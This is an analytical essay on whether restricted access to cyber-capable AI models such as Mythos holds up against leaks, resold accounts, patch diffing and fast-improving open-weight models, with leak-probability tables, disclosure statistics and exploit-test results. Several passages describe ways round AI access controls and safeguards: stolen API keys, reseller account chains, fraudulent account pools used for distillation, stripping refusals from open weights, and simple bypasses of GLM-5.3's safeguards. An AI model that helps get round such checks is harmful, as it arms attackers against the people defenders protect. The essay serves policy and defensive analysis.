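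Outsiders can also gain access by stealing an honest organisation's credentials. Anthropic describes a criminal group, which it suspects of links to the extortion collective ShinyHunters, that stole a company's AI keys from its business software suppliers. The company may have done nothing wrong beyond trusting those suppliers, but the group used one of its keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

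That key worked only on ordinary Claude models. Anthropic's Defense Access tier requires new keys every seven days, so under its rules the key would have stopped working within a week. This limit is useful and takes little effort, but a thief who is still inside the supplier's systems can take the next key too.

### Resold accounts

Anthropic and OpenAI ban the use of their models in China, but a large market for unauthorized access has developed there. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. The building has roughly 30 tenants, according to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. The resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

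The main problem resale creates for a vetting program is that the provider checks one person and someone else uses the model. The provider sees the reseller's account and internet address but not the customer. If the provider closes the account, the reseller moves its customers to another one.

Few resellers do all the work themselves. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes a supply chain in which separate businesses provide the accounts, the phone numbers and the identity checks. Some agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person. Qian cites a precedent in the black market for the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, where iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Because the businesses are separate, closing one reseller leaves its suppliers and customers in place, and a replacement can be running within hours.

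Anthropic's September findings support this description. The company accuses operators affiliated with the Chinese technology firm Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 of these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity.

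These cases involved models that anyone in a supported country could use. But Qian's account is a warning for the lower tiers of vetted programs, because this market already supplies the government IDs and live selfies they rely on. The record of past work that Anthropic requires for its Red Team tier would be harder to buy. The market is probably a greater threat to programs that admit many individuals than to those that admit a few companies.

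An advertisement does not prove that the seller has the model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of resold access, found that many sellers supply a different model from the one they advertise. Qian cites an audit of 17 services in which access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the official version. *Real Money, Fake Models* recommends that researchers who use such a service test it in at least three separate sessions, because large swings in accuracy suggest that the seller is switching models. The same doubt applies to any offer of Mythos until somebody has tested what buyers receive.

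### Copies of the tool itself

Cobalt Strike is a penetration-testing program for red teams. Its owner, the security firm Fortra, screens buyers. Criminals avoid the screening by downloading pirated copies from illegal marketplaces, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. These copies are usually older versions, and state-sponsored groups have also used the program, according to SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*.

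In 2021, attackers used a pirated copy against Ireland's public health service. By the time they demanded a ransom, they had taken over more than 80% of its computer systems and forced an organisation of more than 100,000 people offline, according to Microsoft. Over two years, hackers used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices, though presumably fewer were infected.

Fortra's screening had no effect on copies already in circulation. In 2023, the company joined Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share information about threats, to try to shut down servers that hosted pirated copies. On March 31, a federal court in New York allowed the three to seize domain names and take down the servers, as Vumetric's *Microsoft and Fortra crack down on malicious Cobalt Strike servers* (2023) reported. In July 2024, a police operation led by Britain's National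 Crime Agency gave service providers in 27 countries a list of 690 suspect internet addresses, and the providers took down 593 of them.

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that the number of unauthorised copies observed in use fell by 80% over two years. Fortra and its partners also seized more than 200 malicious domains. On average, they now take servers down within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide.

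The 80% figure comes from the company that sells the program, and it covers only observed copies. Some of the drop may reflect criminals hiding their servers better or switching to another tool. Even so, the drop is large, and the takedowns are a plausible cause.

The campaign was also slow and expensive. It began more than ten years after Cobalt Strike first appeared, and the police operation alone followed a three-year investigation involving seven countries. The campaign relied on criminals running the program through servers that investigators can find on the internet. Someone who copied an AI model and ran it on private hardware might never expose such a server.

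### How the risk grows with the number of members

Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that leaks are independent. The chance that none of *n* organisations leaks that year is 0.99^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is about 39% for 50 organisations, roughly the size of Project Glasswing in April, and about 87% for 200, roughly its size after the June expansion.

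| Approved organisations | Chance of a leak in six months | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% | 98% |

A restricted program only has to prevent leaks for as long as the head start would otherwise last. For Mythos, Anthropic forecast in June that this would be 6 to 12 months, so the six-month column covers the low end of that range. On these assumptions, a program of 50 would probably last six months without a leak, but a program of 200 probably would not.

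Better security at each member organisation helps, but the level required soon becomes very high. In a program of 200 organisations, keeping the yearly chance of any leak at 10% would require each organisation's yearly chance of a leak to be about 0.05%, or one in 1,900.

In practice, leaks are correlated, because many members may use the same contractor or business software, and one breach can expose several of them at once. If each member's risk stays at 1% a year, sharing suppliers makes it less likely that any member leaks in a given year but more likely that many do. In the extreme case, where all 200 members could leak only through one common supplier, the chance of a leak would be 1% a year, but that leak would expose all of them.

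Organisations also differ in size. Lindner warned about thousands of individual users, and a bank that gives a model to 2,000 engineers is presumably more likely to leak it than one that gives it to ten. This is a good reason for the user caps in Anthropic's higher tiers. The formula also leaves out the provider's own contractors, who were the source of the April leak.

### What a provider can take back

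The damage from a leak depends heavily on whether the provider can end it. When outsiders use a hosted model, the provider can close their session, cancel the key or turn off the model. After the June export order, Anthropic turned off its newest models for everyone but, as Constantin reported, left an older one running for some customers. On June 30, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

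Cutting off access on this scale is a crude way to deal with a leak, because approved defenders lose the tool too. It also can't undo what an intruder has already done. If the Discord group had used Mythos to look for flaws in a popular program, the group would still have the results after Anthropic closed its access. The provider can limit the damage only by noticing the intruder quickly.

A leaked description of a flaw is different because nobody can recall it. Microsoft could expel DPTech, but it could not remove the code from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it. The harm shrinks as users install the patch. Wee advised customers to install it as soon as possible, and those who had already done so were protected.

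A copied tool can stay useful for years. The attackers who shut down Ireland's health service used an old version of Cobalt Strike. Fortra keeps updating the program's protections against piracy, but those updates don't affect copies that criminals already have. Likewise, once someone has taken a copy of a model's weights, the developer can't disable that copy by changing a password.

The leak calculation matters more when members receive a copy of the model than when the provider hosts it. An 87% chance that some outsider will use a hosted model for a few days may be acceptable if the provider watches closely. The same chance of a leak would be disastrous for a program that gives each of its 200 members the model file, because the first leak could supply every attacker who wants a copy. A provider that wants many members therefore has a strong reason to keep the tool on its own servers.

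### Whether a leaky limit still helps

Supporters of restricted access can reply that an imperfect limit is enough if it makes attacks more expensive and leaves evidence of who carried them out. The record partly supports this reply, though more for hosted models than for anything attackers can copy.

In one case that Anthropic reports, Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract Fable's cyber capabilities to improve its own model, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled enough of the results. Its staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker. Fable's safeguards protected Fable, but they helped defenders only to the extent that Fable was more capable than the next-best model Zhipu could reach.

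The resale market is less encouraging. Qian concludes that blocking access makes it more expensive, which creates a profitable business for anyone who can provide it for less. That business has been so successful in China that some resellers charge a tenth of the official price. But buyers can't be sure which model they are getting, and the reseller can keep a copy of everything they send. A student may not care, but a criminal planning a break-in would be giving the details to a stranger who might sell them.

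Large searches for flaws also cost a lot of money. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* describes running Mythos for hours across code as big as the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, as spectacularly expensive. The security firm Palo Alto Networks reportedly spent about a million dollars on such work. An intruder with a stolen key charges every search to the account's owner. The owner could hardly miss the bill for a large search, but could much more easily overlook a short search for a flaw in one small program.

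Restricted programs do produce evidence of who misused them. Microsoft knew what it had told its partners, so it could recognise its own information in the public code, and it named the company responsible seven weeks later. Anthropic has traced large pools of fake accounts to particular companies. But this evidence usually comes after the harm. Resale also weakens it, because the trail may end at a reseller who doesn't know or won't reveal who the customer was.

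The invented figures used earlier to explain the access criterion also show how much leakage a restriction can tolerate. Open release gave defenders a margin of 1 over attackers, and restriction cut defenders' gain to 4, so restriction is better as long as attackers gain less than 3 from the tool. A few curious people using a hosted model for two weeks would probably leave attackers' gain well below 3, but a working copy for sale on an illegal marketplace could easily push it higher than that.

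## Releasing patches and findings instead of the tool

Most of these leaks began with someone outside the developer who could use or copy the tool. A developer can avoid giving outsiders that access by running the tool itself on other people's software and sharing only the results, such as a report of a flaw or a proposed fix. It then has no customers to vet, and there are no accounts to resell. The results go mainly to the people who maintain the software, who could already change its code.

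Anthropic works this way with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Members of Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview on their own systems, while Anthropic ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet depends on.

This approach has drawbacks of its own. The developer chooses what to scan, so a hospital with unusual software can't use the tool to scan it. The results can also help attackers, because a report describes an unfixed flaw and a patch shows where the flaw was.

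### From a scan to an installed fix

The scan produces candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked. At this stage only Anthropic knows about them. It sends some of them to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the flaw, decides whether it is real and judges how serious it is. The firms need full details to do this, so each firm is another place where an unfixed flaw could leak.

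Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a project's maintainers receive a private report, which includes a candidate fix if the company's tools can produce one. Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

Reporting a flaw also starts a deadline for publishing it. For reports sent in 2026, Anthropic aims to publish after 90 days, or sooner if a patch comes out. For reports sent from January 1, 2027, the limit falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension for maintainers who are making progress. The 2027 rules also set a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator if maintainers don't reply within 15 days. Shorter deadlines put pressure on maintainers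 and warn users earlier, but when a maintainer misses one, attackers learn about a flaw that has no fix.

Until then, the public sees little. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of its findings, and each entry starts as a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the hash. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), severity ratings appear after the report has gone out. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends.

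Writing the fix can reveal the flaw before the fix is released, because open-source maintainers often discuss and store code changes in public. When the fix is ready, they release a new version, usually with an advisory that identifies the flaw. For flaws reported in 2026, Anthropic generally waits 45 days after the release before it publishes full technical details, so that users have time to update. The 2027 rules shorten this wait to 30 days. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the fix is released, so its count doesn't show how many users have installed the fix.

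The companies in Project Glasswing follow a similar process for their own findings. At first they had to keep those findings inside the program. Anthropic relaxed the rule in May, partly under pressure from lawmakers and others who argued that it could disadvantage smaller organisations (Quartz, 2026).

### How many findings became fixes

By May 22, 2026, the scan had produced 23,019 candidate flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from the outside firms, had assessed 1,752 of those. They confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, according to Anthropic.

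The table covers flaws of every severity. The May figures for review and acknowledgement come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). "Reported" means sent to maintainers, not made public, a distinction Coopersmith drew in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
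|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Most candidates had no outside reviewer. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace, and it has confirmed many flaws that it lacks the capacity to report. It has also sent many reports without this review, sometimes because the maintainers asked for them. In November, these made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. Some of them may be false alarms, and the maintainers have to check them.

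Patching has fallen further behind reporting. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but maintainers received more than six new reports for every new patch. Maintainers also seem to be struggling to answer reports, since the share they had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day period, some open-source maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

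The 90-day period explains much less by November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60% of those 1,596 reports would have had no known patch more than five months later. The real share may be lower because some of the reports were duplicates, which Anthropic has since removed from its totals, but the overload looks like the main cause.

Companies that scan their own code have done much better. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these companies fixing their own software instead of going through volunteers. For open-source projects, paying reviewers and maintainers would probably protect more people than paying for another scan.

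Some of that help has started to arrive. On June 25, the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, which gives critical open-source projects a shared security response team and a single disclosure process. *Policy Pulse* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the roughly 20 founding members of Akrites.

### Doubts about the figures

The security expert Bruce Schneier criticized the May results in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), writing that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that there was "something fishy about the data". He also objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Anthropic withholds them because publishing an unfixed flaw puts users at risk, which is the usual reason in the industry. This is a good reason to hide individual flaws, but hiding them also prevents outsiders from checking the totals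 until months later.

Schneier on Security's earlier essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argued that nobody could judge Anthropic's best examples without knowing how often the model's unfiltered output was wrong. Anthropic now publishes a rate for the findings that outside firms have reviewed, and in November the firms confirmed 94.2% as real. But Help Net Security reported a warning from Echo, a software supply-chain company, that the flaws sent for review were unlikely to be a random sample. The rate may show only how good the best candidates were. It also counts duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix.

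VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, has checked the ledger twice. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without Anthropic disclosing them. It estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at the pace so far. The backlog of unreported candidates has grown from about 21,400 in May to about 32,900 in November, though many of these may be duplicates or false alarms.

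In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the ledger with Anthropic's headline figures about five months into the project. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger showed only 202. Part of this gap probably exists because Anthropic's policy is not to reveal a finding until the disclosure period ends. Garrity also found that the ledger had received only two bulk updates, which would leave it out of date for long stretches.

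He also noted that the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made him doubt the high rate of confirmed flaws. The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new hash. His evidence of delays is stronger. In 18 cases, the maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. If other people are finding the same flaws independently, attackers may be finding them too.

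Maintainers disagreed with Claude's severity ratings much more often than the outside firms did. The firms gave the same rating as Claude for 88% of the findings they reviewed. Among findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers, according to Garrity. In one case, Claude rated a flaw in the Temporal server software critical, but its maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Maintainers know how people use their software, which a model can easily miss if it reads only the code. Ratings that are too high misdirect maintainers who use them to decide what to fix first.

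These checks are all consistent with the basic pattern that finding flaws has become far easier than fixing them. But they suggest that a funder should judge a program like this by confirmed fixes, because the number of candidates is a poor measure of how many users are safer.

### What a patch gives away

Once a fix is public, patch diffing puts everyone who hasn't installed the fix at risk. People compared patches by hand long before language models existed, and some of them were defenders. When the discoverers of the flaw behind the Blaster worm refused to publish any details, a developer of intrusion-prevention software compared the unpatched and patched versions of Windows to write protections against it. He describes this in Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008).

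That post was a reply to *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, in which Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues described software they had built that used the old and new versions of a program to produce inputs that attack the old one. The software succeeded on all five Microsoft programs they tried, usually within a few minutes. They concluded that anyone who has received a patch should be treated as having an exploit. Microsoft sent out its updates in stages, so the first people to receive a patch could attack those still waiting.

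Errata Security objected that these were not fully working attacks. Some of the inputs at first only crashed the program, and the software automated only the quickest of about five steps. But Errata Security also estimated that, for a major flaw, someone probably had a working exploit within 24 hours of the patch.

Open-source fixes can reveal a flaw before there is an update to install. In May 2026, Hyunwoo Kim found that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes how he followed the standard procedure by telling a closed list of security engineers about the danger while posting the new fix in public without explaining it. Someone else noticed the change and worked out what it meant. According to jericho.blog's *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead* (2026), a working exploit was public five days before the agreed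 secrecy period was due to end.

AI makes this kind of secrecy harder to keep. Anil Madhavapeddy, a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, reported that a website was receiving probes about ten minutes after developers shared a fix for discussion (Willison, 2026). He also found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw from only a rough description. He concluded that open-source projects would have to change how they respond to security problems, in a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026).

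The monthly number of published high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities also rose to more than 3.5 times its previous record after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to the research group Epoch AI. Each publication gives defenders a chance to update their systems, but attackers can exploit the flaw before they do.

### Anthropic's test of patches as a guide to attack

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott et al., June 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn patches into working exploits. Attackers had often needed weeks to do this. The WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch in 2017, and attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of the 25 N-days that the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020.

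The first part of the test used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. Each model received the public change to the source code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the software from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and the researchers withheld Mozilla's private bug reports and the test Mozilla's developers wrote to check the fix. Each model had three attempts at each patch.

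The models first had to make the old version crash without crashing the new one, which showed that they had found the right flaw. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 patches. Its first success took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took less than 40 minutes. Opus 4.8, a public model, succeeded on 11 patches, and the older Opus 4.5 succeeded on two.

The next task was to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a secret file. Mythos Preview produced eight such exploits in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8 produced two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one each.

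The second part used 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from Microsoft's public advisory, the output of standard analysis tools, and the compiled program before and after each patch. Mythos Preview crashed the unpatched system using 18 of the 21 flaws, all within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. For eight of them, it produced a complete exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. No other model in the test produced a complete exploit.

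The test also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide which patches to install first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered crashes with 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one rated unlikely. Microsoft bases its ratings on human attackers, so administrators who postpone an update because of a low rating may be taking a bigger risk than they realise.

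Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person with no specialised expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars. The test supports their claims about speed and cost well, but it gives less support to the claim about expertise. Anthropic's researchers built the test environment and the programs that checked each result, and no novice tried to do the same. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that an ordinary customer of the public models would face.

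There are other limits on what an exploit could do. The Firefox exploits attacked one component running by itself, so an attacker would still have to get through the full browser's other defences. The Windows flaws help only someone who can already run programs on the machine. In both cases, the attacker would also have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which the test covered.

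Attackers have since carried out those steps with AI too. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign that began on 31 August, when one person directed a few hundred AI agents at print-management software. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into a first victim in under four hours. The security firm GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations, about half of them schools, in 48 countries. The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, so no vetting program could have stopped the campaign.

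In November, Google reported finding an AI system that turned patches into exploits without human involvement, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google's researchers found the system on an attacker's exposed server, where it watched popular web applications for updates and launched its exploits automatically.

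### Exploit time against rollout time

How much a faster exploit matters depends on how quickly users install the patch. Xiao and colleagues use the timeline of Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing updates, as a reference and consider it fairly fast. The service typically takes seven days from a patch's release to offer it to 90% of enrolled devices, and it forces a restart on day 11. In an organisation with 10,000 Windows computers, 1,000 would not yet have been offered the patch on day 7. Many of the other 9,000 may still be running the old code because they have installed the patch but not restarted.

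Suppose an attacker needs one day to build an exploit, which is a cautious assumption given the results above. A computer that restarts only when forced to is then exposed for ten days. If the attacker needs two weeks, as with the public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw in 2023, the same computer on the same update schedule isn't exposed at all.

Devices would be patched much faster if updates didn't need a restart. Since May 2026, Autopatch has by default given eligible devices updates that take effect as soon as they are installed. *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, 2026) reported that four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each had patched 90% of them in half the usual time. Some updates, such as April's, still need a restart.

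In the example, if every computer waits for the forced restart, the total exposure is 10,000 computers for ten days, or 100,000 computer-days. If the patch instead works immediately, and reaches the first 9,000 computers at a steady rate over seven days and the last 1,000 over the next four, the total falls to about 31,000 computer-days. About a quarter of that comes from the last tenth of the computers, so an organisation that wants to reduce it further should probably start with those.

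These day counts describe a schedule that administrators can change, and they don't measure when every computer was safe. In an older set of defaults, Microsoft's *Windows update policies* gave a small test group a deadline of zero days for routine updates and the broadest group five days, with a grace period of up to two more days. Updates are staged because a faulty one does less damage if only a test group has installed it. Computers that are switched off or unmanaged can take much longer than 11 days to get an update.

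Brumley and colleagues suggested a way to make staged delivery safer. A software maker could send out the patch in encrypted form and publish a short key once most devices had a copy. Everyone could then install it at about the same time, and attackers would learn nothing from the patch before the key was published. But users would wait longer for the fix, which is a bad tradeoff if some attackers already know about the flaw. The method also does little for open-source software when the fix is already visible in the public code.

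### Which outputs help attackers most

Some outputs help attackers far more than others, and the ranking below starts with the most helpful. The ranking is a judgement based partly on the June test, which did not compare the outputs directly.

Detailed reports would help an attacker most, because they explain a flaw that usually has no fix, often with instructions for reproducing it. The models in the June test had to work these things out from a patch. By November, Anthropic had sent reports to the maintainers of 680 projects, so many people now hold information about unfixed flaws. Anthropic's own collection is an even better target. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers after their review. That leaves up to about 4,100 others, some of them duplicates or already known. A thief who copied the collection would get many of the benefits of Mythos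 without access to it.

An attacker can read exactly what changed in a source-code patch, and for open-source software the change is often public before users can install it. For the Firefox patches in the June test, the median delay was 19 days. Mozilla has since started releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly, which shortens the delay without hiding the changes.

Binary updates, which contain only the compiled program, are harder to read, though this matters less than it used to. Mythos Preview built exploits for 8 of the 18 Firefox patches and 8 of the 21 Windows patches. The two sets of flaws were too different for a fair comparison, but withholding the Windows source code didn't stop the model. The main advantage of a binary update is that users can usually start installing it as soon as attackers can start studying it.

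Fixes on a provider's own servers reveal much less. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, used Mythos Preview to find 2,000 bugs in its critical systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. When a company like this fixes its private code, outsiders normally don't see the code before or after the fix, and customers have nothing to install. The same isn't true of software on people's own phones and computers. If the flaw is in an open-source component, the company also has to report it to the maintainers, or the component's other users stay exposed.

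Rewrites that remove a whole class of flaws probably help attackers least. Many of the vulnerabilities on Anthropic's public list are memory errors, which languages such as Rust are designed to prevent. Rewriting a component in one of these languages can remove hundreds of possible flaws at once, including some that nobody has found, without revealing any one of them. Xiao and colleagues consider this a more durable solution than faster patching, though they note that it can't remove every route for an attack. It is also slow and expensive, and it doesn't protect users who stay on the old version.

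## Withholding model weights and how soon open models catch up

Vetting users and releasing only patches both stop working if attackers get a copy of the model, so developers of restricted models withhold the weights. This denies attackers the capability only until someone publishes an equally good open model. In cybersecurity, recent estimates of that delay mostly fall between four and seven months.

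### What closed weights preserve

A developer that withholds a model's weights can monitor requests, refuse some of them, cut off a user and update the safeguards. All four depend on requests passing through computers the developer controls. If attackers find a way around a filter, the developer can change the filter for every user at once.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, only the user can see what a private copy is doing, and the developer's filters no longer screen requests. The developer also can't cancel or update a copy that someone has downloaded. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but people with the weights can often remove those refusals easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

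Many developers of open models also sell a hosted version, which they can monitor. An attacker who worries about being monitored can run a private copy instead.

Closed weights make safeguards possible, but the developer still has to build them. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They first published results on July 23, a few days before the planned release of the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

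### The British comparison of open and closed models

In an earlier study from the same summer, AISI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones. It looked for older closed models that performed about as well as two leading open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open model's.

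The first test used 70 narrow tasks covering skills such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. The easiest needed a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest would normally need an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

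The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and weaker than the best closed models on cyber tasks. AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

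In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed models by six to ten months, so the gap seems to be narrowing.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer networks than narrow tasks to test models on. A model that stalls halfway through a network may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan, and the scores don't show which. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

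A bigger limitation is that the open models in the study only matched closed models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat those jumps.

The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, although repetition doesn't help with a step the model can't do at all.

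### Measurements since then

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best closed models. On the same simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The gap was wider for exploits. UK AISI and CAISI tested the models on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The strongest closed models ran their own code on the target for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 did so for none.

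Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* helps explain how a model can be weak at one of these tests and fairly good at the other. Irregular, a security testing company, ran its own copy of the model and found it particularly effective at adapting public exploit techniques to turn partial access into a complete attack. A badly defended network offers many chances to do that, while exploiting a browser flaw may require a new technique.

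Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and sells the safeguarded alternative. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model used them to build attacks that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The attacks worked against six recent Firefox releases, and the model needed only about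 $1,000 of computing to carry one out.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and by Anthropic's own assessment, a roughly comparable open model appeared four to five months later. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months. One company released an open model at roughly this level sooner than that, but the forecast was about many companies.

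Epoch AI's index of cyber ability gives a slightly longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scores as high as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) repeated the comparison with "6-7 months ago" in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23. The Mythos announcement came about six to seven months before that date, so Epoch AI and Anthropic may be describing the same gap from different starting points.

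The starting point matters because a lag grows every day until the next strong open release. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows this with Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights came out on November 4, it matched a score that a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the gap had grown to 93 days. Raschka used an index of general ability, so these figures don't measure the lag in hacking ability. He also counts only publicly available closed models, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

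| Source | Open model | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

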